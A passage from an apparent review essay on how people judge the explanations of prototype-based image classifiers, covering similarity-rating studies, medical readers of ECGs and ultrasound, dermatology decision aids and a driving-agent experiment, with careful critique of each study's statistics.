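People gave higher ratings to prototypes of a species they judged to be correct. In the ProtoTree study, those prototypes received an average of 2.4, compared with 2.0 for prototypes of a species judged to be incorrect. For ProtoPNet, the averages were 2.9 and about 2.0. Random clicking would not produce these differences, but people could produce them without looking closely at the matches if they first decided that a prediction was right and then rated its prototypes generously.

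The ProtoPNet correlations are harder to interpret. The model's scores are not on a common scale across photographs, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the study where people chose among four predictions and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the study where they judged one prediction at a time.

Here, a negative correlation means that people and the model agree, although it would normally mean that they disagree. Kim and colleagues treat the lack of a significant negative correlation as the sign of a gap, so they must have expected agreement to produce a negative value. This makes sense if they numbered the prototypes from 1 for the model's best match to 10 for its worst. If people gave average ratings of 3.5, 2.8 and 2.0 to the prototypes ranked 1, 2 and 3, the ratings would fall as the rank numbers rose,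 and the correlation would be −1 even though people and the model agreed on the order.

Both reported values therefore point towards agreement, but neither is statistically significant. The p-values match those expected from ten data points, which suggests that Kim and colleagues compared the ten ranks with the average rating at each rank. With ten points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so a real but moderate relationship would often not be significant. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people's ratings and ProtoPNet's ranking are unrelated.

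The result counts somewhat against a very strong relationship between how good the model considers a match and how similar people find it. Fifty people rated several explanations each, so each of the ten averages could rest on hundreds of ratings, and much of the disagreement between individuals would cancel out. If people clearly saw the model's better matches as more similar, the averages should have come out nearly in order.

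Even a perfect correlation would not show how many of the model's matches people accept, and researchers need to know this to judge whether an explanation makes sense to people. People might agree with the model about which of ten matches is best and still think that the parts in every match look nothing alike. They might also find all ten matches similar and disagree with the model only about the order.

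### Choosing between matches

Davoodi and colleagues tried to measure this, partly because they thought HIVE was flawed. They objected to its rating scale, its coverage of only two part-prototype models and one dataset, and its rectangular boxes around prototypes, which can include more than the activated area. They also objected that HIVE grouped prototypes by species and hid the model's scores, although the models compare an image with prototypes of every species and use the scores.

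The objections about coverage and boxes are fair, but hiding the scores was the right choice for similarity ratings because a visible score would have suggested an answer. Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE relied on class labels although participants might not know 200 bird species. That could matter for judging predictions, but participants don't need to know the species to judge whether two wings look alike.

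Davoodi and colleagues trained six part-prototype classifiers: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool, TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW. TesNet replaces ProtoPNet's prototypes with "basis concepts" and trains those of each class to be at right angles to one another so that they capture different features. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and SPARROW adds training terms meant to make each prototype distinct and narrow in meaning. For comparison, they added ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups those that a trained network represents similarly, but doesn't classify images itself.

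The researchers used photographs of birds from CUB, cars from Stanford Cars, and cats, dogs and their wild relatives from ImageNet. They took the first image in each class's folder for birds and cars, and the first fifteen for the ImageNet animals. They showed the prototypes that mattered most to each classification, since a prototype with little influence might not be present in the image. A yellow outline marked the area where the activation map exceeded 70%.

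The participants were again Mechanical Turk workers, who had to answer seven practice questions without a mistake to take part. The researchers also chose the answers to two of every ten later questions in advance, and excluded workers who failed these questions. This keeps out careless workers, though it may also keep out some careful ones whose sense of similarity differs from the researchers'.

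Each question about matches showed two pairs of images, each pair from a different method. A pair consisted of a prototype and the region it had matched or, for ACE, two segments from the same group. In the comparative version, people had to pick the pair whose marked regions were more alike. In the absolute version, they could also answer "Both" or "None". In a similar experiment, people saw two prototypes without their matches and had to say which marked region contained only relevant, identifying parts of the subject.

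| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Matches preferred when people had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 71.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 46.1% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | 51.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.3% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | 22.6% |

The contrast between the first two columns is the most important result. People thought almost all of TesNet's prototypes showed a meaningful part, but they accepted fewer than half of its matches. The gap is even wider for ProtoTree. A developer who checks only the stored prototypes, for example by printing out a ProtoTree, could easily conclude that the model is interpretable and miss that most of its comparisons look wrong to people.

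The matches also came from influential prototypes, so the low rates cannot be blamed on comparisons that barely affected the prediction.

Several of these models were meant to improve on ProtoPNet, but only TesNet did better than it on matches. The difference between the two in the absolute version is too small to mean much. People made 1,984 comparisons, so each method appeared in about 570 of them, and sampling error alone could produce a gap of three percentage points.

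### Did the wording lower the figures?

The absolute version was arguably still comparative. Its instructions first told people to select the pair that was "conceptually closer" than the other, and only then explained the options "Both" and "None". Someone who followed the first instruction might select only the better of two good matches, and the method that produced the other match would lose an acceptance it deserved.

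The experiment on prototypes is a good test of this objection, because it had the same layout and also asked for the best option first. When TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes appeared side by side, people accepted 98% of TesNet's and 92% of ProtoTree's. These rates add up to 190%, so people must have chosen "Both" at least 90% of the time. The layout therefore didn't stop them from accepting two prototypes at once.

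For the matches too, a "Both" adds to the acceptance rate of both methods and a "None" adds to neither, so the two rates in a pairing add up to less than 100% whenever "None" is more common than "Both". This is true of all 21 pairings of the seven methods. For ProtoPool and ACE, the rates add up to about 58%, so people chose "None" about 42 percentage points more often than "Both". The rates would add up to 100% if people had picked the better match every time, so the low figures come from people rejecting both matches.

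The wording could still have made people strict. The instructions gave a cat's face and paws as an example of regions to reject, and told people to select regions that were visually and conceptually "very similar". People might therefore have rejected matches they found only moderately similar. Davoodi and colleagues also report no acceptance rate for matches chosen by people, such as two heads of the same species in the same pose. Such a rate would show how close to 100% a good model could come. So 43% is best understood as the share of matches that passed a fairly strict test.

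The word "conceptually" and the example of the face and paws may also have encouraged people to check whether both regions show the same part of the body. Someone who does so might accept a red crown as a match for a brown one. In Goodman's terms, the instructions suggest a respect in which to compare the regions, and a birdwatcher might choose a different one.

The ranking of the methods is much less certain than the finding that scores were low overall. When people had to choose between ProtoPNet and ACE, they preferred ProtoPNet's match 87% of the time. In the absolute version of this comparison, which used new images, they accepted 31% of ProtoPNet's matches and 29% of ACE's. People preferred TesNet to Deformable ProtoPNet by 75% to 25% when they had to choose, but TesNet scored lower in the absolute version, with 46% to Deformable ProtoPNet's 53%. With roughly 94 comparisons per pairing,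 chance could explain a few percentage points but is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. The choice of images, or the way people used the extra options, must have greatly affected the results.

Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoPool both scored more than twice as high as ProtoPNet on Huang and colleagues' automatic consistency test. Yet in the results above, people who had to choose preferred ProtoPNet's matches to Deformable ProtoPNet's in 60% of comparisons and to ProtoPool's in 66%. TesNet did best of the five models on both measures. The comparison is rough, because the two groups trained their own models with different backbones and Huang and colleagues' figures are for birds only. But the comparison gives little reason to use consistency scores in place of human judgements.

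### Judging prototypes without their matches

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, asked 15 people about the prototypes of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. To avoid questions that only a bird expert could answer, they used ten classes from ImageNet-30, a collection of photographs of 30 clearly distinct kinds of object.

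First, participants saw prototypes and guessed which of the ten classes each one belonged to. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. The researchers then revealed the class and asked how useful each prototype was for identifying it. Participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful.

Some of ProtoPNet's prototypes for the snowmobile class show the entire vehicle, and one such picture is enough to guess the class. People can therefore recognise a class from a set of prototypes even when most of them add little. ProtoTree's score is lower because many classes share the tests near the top of the tree, so the first few prototypes on a path may have nothing to do with the final answer.

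ProtoTree's 20% and the 90% that Davoodi and colleagues found come from different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Most people would accept a sharp picture of an animal's ear as an identifying part of the animal, but it doesn't help much in telling one class from nine others. "Interpretable" can refer to either quality, so a percentage of interpretable prototypes is of little use without the exact question.

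Sinhamahapatra and colleagues looked at matches themselves, rather than asking their participants whether they looked alike, and thought that most ProtoPNet prototypes matched "somewhat similar" patches. This is a more favourable impression than Davoodi and colleagues' workers had, perhaps because "somewhat similar" is a lower standard. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also found clear failures. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles, and one of a rusty blackbird's neck matched eyes and beaks.

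Some of the failures occurred with pictures far simpler than photographs, so complicated images are not the only cause of strange matches. The researchers generated scenes of plain three-dimensional shapes, such as cubes, spheres and cones, and defined each class by the shapes it contained. One ProtoTree prototype showed the edges of a cube but matched a sphere. In another set of scenes, all of ProtoPNet's prototypes for one class showed background, although the model was highly accurate.

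### Medical students and heart traces

The studies described so far asked people without special training about everyday images. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, asked trained readers about electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as wavy lines. A prototype in their models is a one-second stretch of a real patient's ECG.

The ProtoSSL study examined whether prototypes learned without diagnoses would still make sense to people. ProtoSSL first learns 1,000 prototypes from more than eight million ECGs, without using diagnoses. Training rewards the network when two recordings of the same patient produce similar patterns of similarity scores. The method then assigns to each diagnosis the prototypes that score higher on ECGs with that diagnosis than on ECGs without it. Finally, it projects each prototype onto a recording from a patient with that diagnosis.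 The comparison model learned its prototypes from labelled ECGs from the start, much as ProtoPNet does.

Seven final-year medical students with formal training in reading ECGs judged both models on the same 20 ECGs, without knowing which model was which. The set included five ECGs for each of four diagnoses: a heart attack affecting the front of the heart, two kinds of blocked electrical conduction, and extra heartbeats. For each ECG, the students said whether each model's prototype was a good example of the diagnosis, and then whether it was a convincing match for the new ECG.

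| Question | ProtoSSL | Model trained on diagnoses | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25 points (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Convincing match with the new ECG | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15 points (5 to 25) |

The p-value was 0.0156 for both questions, the lowest the test can give with seven people. Each student can favour either model, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, and the two in which all seven favour the same model make up 2/128, or 0.0156. All seven students must therefore have accepted more of ProtoSSL's prototypes and more of its matches.

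The students agreed much less about individual ECGs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29. Given how often they said yes overall, this means two students gave the same answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 65% expected by chance. Even among people with the same training at the same school, there was often no single human judgement for a model to match.

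The label-trained model classified better than ProtoSSL, but its explanations were less convincing. On the study's dataset, it scored 0.900 on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while ProtoSSL scored 0.881. Roads and Love found something similar for ordinary networks. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate diagnoses well but are less typical of them.

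This explanation is consistent with the concern that labels distort similarity, but the study can't confirm it because ProtoSSL had also learned from millions more ECGs than the comparison model had. Song and colleagues trained a third model on the large collection with labels, but the students didn't rate it. Ratings of that model would have separated the effect of labels from the effect of more data.

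The students' 83%, and even the 68% for the label-trained model, are also not comparable with the 43% for TesNet. Song and colleagues included only ECGs that both models had diagnosed correctly, and chose clear cases with one dominant abnormality. Projection had taken each prototype from a patient with the same diagnosis, so the two traces should usually share that diagnosis's typical shape. The students were also asked to consider whether the trace was a clear, clinically appropriate example of the diagnosis, so a "convincing match" could partly mean a good prototype. They could see each model's similarity score too, and a high number may have influenced them even though they were instructed to judge the shape of the trace instead.

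A clearer example of a condition is not always the better match for a particular patient. In one heart attack case that the researchers describe, all seven students accepted ProtoSSL's prototype and five accepted the other model's, but six accepted ProtoSSL's match and all seven accepted the other model's.

### Generated prototypes

Projection ensures that a prototype comes from a real image. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives this up to explain classifiers whose training data are unavailable, for instance because they are private medical records. ProDG takes an existing classifier and looks for separate visual features in its internal numbers. It then adjusts the input to an image generator until the generated pictures strongly activate one feature at a time. To explain a prediction, it shows generated pictures for the features that contributed most.

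Similarity matters even more here because the picture doesn't correspond to a real training example. In an online questionnaire, Borycki and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the prototypes looked to the input image and whether they could see the prototypes' features in it. The paper's text gives neither the results nor the number of participants.

It does report two other results. In one task, people saw two explanations for an image and chose the one that better matched it. One explanation started from the classes the model had most strongly activated, and the other started from random classes. On ImageNet, people picked the first 73% of the time for ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, which both take their prototypes from real images. People picked it less often for birds, where the classes look more alike. In the other task, people chose which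 of the three methods best explained an image. ProDG had the best average rank at 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20.

These ranks are all close to 2, the average if nobody had a preference. The paper's claims about significance also can't all be right. Borycki and colleagues describe the gaps between ProDG and InfoDisent (0.10) and between InfoDisent and EPIC (0.25) as significant, but not the gap between ProDG and EPIC (0.35). The test compares every gap with the same threshold, so if the two smaller gaps are significant, the largest must be too.

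The 73% is more useful, since it suggests that people can often see a connection between a generated picture and the image it explains. But this test is much easier than asking people whether a particular patch of shell looks like another, because a picture of a tortoise should match a photograph of a tortoise better than a picture of something random would.

### Judges, outlines and the choice of images

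The way researchers mark a region can change what people think they are rating. Davoodi and colleagues show a case where the activation map highlights background, but ProtoPNet's rectangle also includes part of the subject. A person who sees the rectangle may accept the match because of the subject, while someone who sees an outline of the highlighted area would notice the background. An outline follows the map more closely and probably leads to lower ratings.

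An outlined patch can reflect the map accurately even if the map doesn't reflect what the network used. If a prototype's score depends on most of the bird, as Wolf and colleagues' maps suggest, people who compare two small outlined patches are judging something narrower than what the network compared. Some matches might look more sensible if people could see everything that contributed to the score. This weakens the ratings as evidence about latent space, but not much as evidence about explanations, because users of these models normally see boxes and maps.

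HIVE used boxes to mark the matched parts and Davoodi and colleagues used outlines, and both found poor agreement for ProtoTree. Changing the display alone is therefore unlikely to remove the problem, although neither study showed people the same matches with both boxes and outlines.

The choice of matches also affects the results. An explanation from ProtoPNet includes both weak and strong matches, and people in HIVE's studies rated them without knowing which were which. Davoodi and colleagues showed only influential prototypes, which should have favoured the models. Song and colleagues narrowed the selection further by leaving out every case that either model got wrong. They acknowledge that this may overestimate the quality of the explanations people would see in practice. To estimate how often users would see a convincing match, researchers would have to sample images at random from those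 the model will handle, including ones it gets wrong.

Whether crowd workers or trained readers are the better judges depends on who will use the explanation. A birdwatcher might notice a faint stripe above the eye that two birds share and accept a match that a crowd worker rejects. She might also reject a match between two brown wings that look identical to a crowd worker, because the bars on them differ. Crowd workers' ratings could therefore be lower or higher than experts' ratings. They are most informative about laypeople and about failures that anyone can see, such as skis matched with wheels.

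Training also gives people a common idea of what to compare. A student who reads an ECG knows that the shape of certain waves matters and the thickness of the line doesn't, whereas two crowd workers may reasonably disagree about whether colour or shape matters more in a wing. But Song and colleagues' students agreed only modestly, so such training helps less than one might hope. There were also only seven students, all from one school, so it is hard to know what cardiologists would say. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would involve domain experts or the intended users.

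Cost is a weaker reason to avoid such studies than many researchers suggest. Participants in HIVE's ProtoPNet studies took an average of 13.6 minutes, and Kim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, so 50 participants would have cost about $136 in wages. Kim and colleagues say the real obstacles are the time and skill needed to design the questions and the interface, and they published their code to reduce both. Doctors' time costs far more, but a few doctors could rate a sample of the matches that crowd workers had already rated, which would show how far to trust the crowd workers' ratings.

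## Studies of what people decide when shown prototypes

Someone who uses a classifier has to decide whether to accept a prediction, what to do when it looks wrong, and whether to use the model at all. These decisions don't follow directly from similarity ratings. A person may find most of a model's matches odd and still accept its predictions, for example because the model is usually right.

### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

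In one of HIVE's two main tasks, Kim and colleagues showed each participant ten bird photographs, each with a prediction and its explanation. Five of the ten predictions were correct. Participants rated how confident they were that each prediction was correct or incorrect. Kim and colleagues hid the species names, so people had to rely on the explanations.

The researchers ran the same task with two kinds of heatmap. GradCAM takes an ordinary network and colours the regions of the photograph that contributed most to a prediction. BagNet is a network that scores small regions separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows those scores.

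| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The last column shows how well they distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw ProtoPNet's explanations did this best, while those who saw ProtoTree's believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones.

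Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and gets 800 right, which is about how accurate both prototype models were. At ProtoPNet's rates, a person would accept 586 of the right predictions and 107 of the wrong ones, so 85% of the accepted predictions would be right. The person would reject the other 214 right predictions and 93 wrong ones, so 70% of the rejected predictions would have been right. A user who doubts a prediction would therefore do better to get a second opinion than to overrule the model. At ProtoTree's rates, 81% of accepted predictions would be right, which is hardly better than the 80% from accepting everything.

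Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one has already been told. This is plausible, but the task can't show that the explanations caused the belief, because it had no group without explanations. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may also have assumed that the model was usually right, which would be sensible in ordinary use but was a poor assumption here because half of the predictions were wrong.

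ProtoPNet's lead over the heatmaps may not come from its matched parts. Its explanations also include the photographs the prototypes came from, so people could see what the predicted species looks like. The *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* describes a version of the heatmap studies in which people also saw three photographs of the predicted species. With GradCAM, belief in right predictions rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, and belief in wrong ones fell from 67.2% to 63.2%. The difference between the two was then 20 points, about the same as ProtoPNet's. With BagNet it was 28 points. A few ordinary photographs, with no matching of parts, were apparently enough to eliminate ProtoPNet's lead. However, they mostly helped people accept right predictions and did little to help them reject wrong ones.

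Kim and colleagues checked whether ProtoTree's poor result came from people not understanding decision trees. They showed people a simple tree for classifying fruit, and people answered 86.5% of the questions about it correctly. In another version of the bird task, people had to pick the first step of ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with. They judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing. So people could follow a tree, but they couldn't reliably tell when one of its steps had gone wrong, which requires judging similarity.

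### Choosing among four explanations

HIVE's other main task asked people to compare explanations. For each photograph, they saw explanations for four species and chose the species they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, people chose the right species 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

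In the ProtoTree version, people saw the model's path up to the last two tests and then decided whether each of those two prototypes was present. Two yes/no answers lead to four possible species, so a person had to get both right. If people were equally good at both tests, a score of 33.8% means they agreed with the model about 58% of the time on each, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The comparison between GradCAM and ProtoPNet was uneven, which weakens GradCAM's score as evidence for heatmaps over prototypes. Kim and colleagues put the four heatmaps for a photograph on a common colour scale, so the species with the strongest evidence kept the strongest colours, and people could pick the most intense heatmap. ProtoPNet's explanations came without scores or activation maps, so people had to judge dozens of matches by eye.

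The results for photographs that the model got wrong support this reading. With GradCAM, people chose the right species for these photographs only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When Kim and colleagues asked them which species the model had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore helped people guess the model's answer but not the bird's species. Kim and colleagues didn't give people wrong ProtoPNet predictions in this task, because its explanations took so long to read. We therefore can't tell from the 54.5% whether people could find the right species when the model was wrong.

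### Why people guessed ProtoPNet's output 96% of the time

Davoodi and colleagues got a much higher figure from a task that sounds similar. They showed people a photograph with the ten prototypes that matched it most strongly and asked which class the model had predicted. Across 607 explanations in total, people guessed correctly 96% of the time for ProtoPNet, 93% for TesNet, 90% for Deformable ProtoPNet, 85% for SPARROW and 49% for ProtoPool.

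In HIVE's four-way task, ProtoPNet had classified every photograph correctly, so choosing the right species meant choosing the model's prediction. People did so 54.5% of the time. The difference between 54.5% and 96% must come mostly from what the explanations contained.

Davoodi and colleagues labelled each prototype with its class number and a confidence value. The strongest match always had a confidence of 100%, and the others were scaled in proportion. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 17, two to class 42 and one to class 8, and the strongest match is from class 17, then the model almost certainly predicted class 17. A person can work this out without looking at the pictures. The researchers even told participants to look at the class numbers, and explained that the model's prediction depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

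Davoodi and colleagues' similarity results suggest that people did something like this. The photographs for both experiments came from the same set, and people had accepted only about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches as similar. If guessing the output had required convincing matches, 96% would have been very hard to reach. ProtoPool's low score is also consistent with this explanation, because its prototypes belong to several classes. The researchers gave each prototype three class numbers, which makes the labels much harder to count. They didn't run a version of the task with blank squares in place of the pictures, which would show how much the pictures contributed.

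The selection of photographs also raised the scores. Davoodi and colleagues kept only cases in which the model would have made the same decision with its ten strongest prototypes alone. This requirement is reasonable, because an explanation that omits the decisive evidence can't fairly test the reader, but it excludes the cases that are hardest to explain. For ProtoPool, only 12% of decisions on CUB stayed the same with ten prototypes, and 39% did with 100 of its 202 prototypes.

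Davoodi and colleagues tested whether people understand the last step of the model, which adds up evidence from the prototypes. Their result is good evidence that people do, at least when each prototype belongs to one class, but it isn't evidence that the similarities make sense to people.

People can predict a model's answers without being able to catch its errors. Suppose a model labels a California gull as a herring gull, and nine of its ten strongest prototypes are herring gulls. A person who sees those prototypes can predict the model's answer and have no idea that it is wrong. People can also trust a model without being able to predict its answers or catch its errors. A claim that prototypes "help users" should therefore specify whether prediction, error detection or trust improved.

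### How much accuracy people would give up

At the end of each HIVE study, Kim and colleagues asked people how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to the model they had just used. They asked this about three situations: recognising birds for education or science, recognising products at a grocery checkout, and interpreting scenes for a self-driving car.

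| Situation | ProtoPNet (two studies) | ProtoTree (three studies) | Average of all 19 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (low risk) | +4.1 and +5.8 points | +3.7 to +5.1 points | +6.2 points |
| Checkout (medium risk) | +6.1 and +7.8 points | +4.2 to +6.4 points | +8.2 points |
| Driving (high risk) | +9.4 and +9.7 points | +5.1 to +9.2 points | +10.9 points |

In all three situations, the people in these studies would on average have accepted the loss of accuracy that Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet (at most 3.5 percentage points). Individual answers varied widely. Some people wrote that they wanted to be able to question a model's reasoning, and others wrote that they would switch models for a gain of one percentage point in accuracy.

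People gave these answers after learning how well they had done on the main task. Their ratings of their own understanding tended to fall then, and several wrote that they had expected a better score. They still wanted a substantial gain in accuracy before giving up explanations that had often failed to help them. Perhaps they valued being able to check a model even if they weren't good at it yet. But the choice was hypothetical, and nobody lost anything by overvaluing the explanations. The answers show that people like having explanations, which would have to be weighed against how the explanations affect their decisions.

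### Similar training examples as explanations

Many systems explain a prediction by showing whole training examples that resemble the new case, without using those examples to make the prediction. Studies of such explanations are relevant here because the reader must also compare a new case with old ones.

Valerie Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ProtoPNet) compared explanations that give examples with ones that list the important features, using tabular and text data. According to *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), they concluded that the examples interfered less with people's own intuitions about the answer, helped them learn about the task and gave them better signals that a prediction was unreliable. This last benefit might arise when, for example, a system predicts that a film review is positive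 but the most similar reviews it can find are lukewarm or about something else, which gives the reader a reason to doubt the prediction.

A large experiment with skin images was less encouraging. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without the help of a model, which was right about ten of them. One group saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Other groups also saw a GradCAM heatmap, a set of similar images or a written explanation from a large language model.

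| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, model right | Change in accuracy, model wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Compared with the prediction alone, similar images raised accuracy by 2.3 points when the model was right and lowered it by 2.4 points when the model was wrong. We would expect this if the images made people follow the model slightly more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Overall accuracy was higher with the images because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. These differences are small, and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between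 the types of explanation.

The images may have failed as a warning because the system retrieved only images with the same label as the prediction. When the model misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, the system showed the person the most similar melanomas it could find. ProtoPNet has a related weakness, because its explanations usually show only prototypes of the predicted class. A system that retrieved the most similar images whatever their label would sometimes show harmless moles next to a prediction of melanoma, which would suggest to the person that the prediction might be wrong.

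Xu and colleagues suggest similar images as a safer choice for the public than written explanations, because the images encourage people to compare actively instead of accepting passively. The table supports the claim that similar images are safer, since written explanations did the most harm when the model was wrong. But similar images did the second most harm, so they are not much of a safeguard.

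Another of their results suggests that people notice poor examples to some extent. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the prediction was correct but the explanation was rated low-quality, written explanations improved people's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did. Badly chosen images apparently persuade people less than badly reasoned paragraphs do, which was a disadvantage here because the predictions were correct.

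Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease themselves. The doctors' accuracy rose from 11.5% to about 33% with the model's help, and its wrong predictions hardly affected them. The researchers attribute this resilience to the doctors' expertise. Medical students relied on the model more on the same task, which supports that explanation. But the result is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because doctors who got only 11.5% of cases right without help had few correct answers that wrong predictions could change.

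Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the doctors did best with the prediction alone. They gained the most in that condition, but its advantage of 8.1 points over written explanations wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.268). Zewe also reports that the people who deferred most to the model had been the worst at the task without it. This is partly because Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they answered correctly only when the model was right. Someone who ignored the model and got its two difficult images wrong would also count, and less skilled people are more likely to do that.

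### Sonographers and the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of prototypes in medical use. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training) estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Normally they would measure the head and look the result up on a growth chart, so nobody is an expert at estimating age by eye.

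The model was a ProtoPNet adapted to the task. It divided ages from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 classes, most of them about two weeks wide, and compared each new image with parts of earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues removed weak connections between prototypes and classes until four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%. They also let a prototype count towards more than one class, because images from neighbouring ages look alike.

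Each participant judged 65 images in three stages, at least 24 hours apart. In the first stage they had no help. In the second they saw the model's estimate, and in the third they also saw its explanation, which consisted of prototypes and heatmaps.

Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. Only the first improvement was significant (p = 0.6 for the second). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its estimate every time.

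The average change was small, but participants differed widely. The table shows how much the error of six of the ten participants changed once they saw explanations. A negative number is an improvement.

| Participant | Change in error | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 days | Showed where the model was looking and improved trust |
| 1 | −7.1 days | Showed where to look, but was sometimes completely off |
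| 3 | −2.8 days | Some explanations related to completely different ages |
| 5 | −0.2 days | Heatmaps and boxes often bore no relation to the test image |
| 8 | +4.4 days | Lost interest in what the algorithm thought |
| 9 | +4.6 days | Interesting to see how the model reached its answer |

Six participants improved and four got worse. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, with a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

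Nicolson and colleagues conclude that clinicians vary in how they respond to explanations. The comments make this believable, but the design leaves some doubt. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement in the third. No group repeated the second stage without explanations, so the study can't show how much a person's error would have changed between sessions anyway. Ten people are also too few to settle the average effect, since their individual changes are compatible with anything from an average improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days.

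To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far people moved towards the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If someone first estimates 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24 and changes the answer to 22.6, the weight of advice is 2.6/4, or 0.65. That was the average in the second stage, and it rose only to 0.71 with explanations, which was not a significant change. Self-reported trust didn't change significantly either, but it moved towards distrust, with agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rising from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5 (p = 0.084). The explanations made participants slightly but significantly more confident in their own estimates, without clearly making those estimates more accurate.

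Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations reduced some people's trust because they didn't match how clinicians judge age by eye. Participant 5 described such a mismatch, saying that the heatmap sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the test image wasn't in the same position.

In the second stage, Participant 8's estimates fell within the model's range 97% of the time. The participant then lost interest in the model because of its explanations and stopped revealing its predictions, and the figure dropped to 69%. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so ignoring it made the estimates worse, even though doubting a model with strange explanations seems sensible.

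Participant 6 took the opposite view and said that an algorithm proven accurate needs no further explanation. Their estimates always fell within the model's range, with and without explanations.

### Predicting when a driving program will fail

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used prototypes to explain a program that had learned to drive a car in a simple racing game. Each type of action, such as accelerating or turning left, has one prototype, which is a whole situation on the track. The system scores the current situation's similarity to each prototype, using a formula of the same form as ProtoPNet's, and chooses its action from the scores.

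Fifty people took part, in two groups of 25. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone then looked at 20 situations and rated how safely the car would drive. The car drove safely in the ten situations from the normal track and failed in the ten from a modified track, which had new types of road and red obstacles.

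The groups gave similar ratings on the normal track. On the modified track, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, and the group with prototypes rated it more accurately. Vamshi and Yang don't report average ratings or a significance test for this difference, so it's hard to know how large or reliable it was.

If the effect is real, people may have produced it without understanding how the program measures similarity. All of the failures happened in scenes that looked unusual, and all of the safe drives in scenes that looked normal. Someone who has seen pictures of normal driving can notice that none of them contains a red obstacle and become suspicious of a scene that does. A few random pictures from the program's training might have worked just as well. The study can't rule this out, because the second group saw no pictures.

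Recognising unfamiliar situations is still useful, because they often cause failures. But it wouldn't help with errors in situations that look normal, which the study didn't include.

### When a visible mismatch should worry the user

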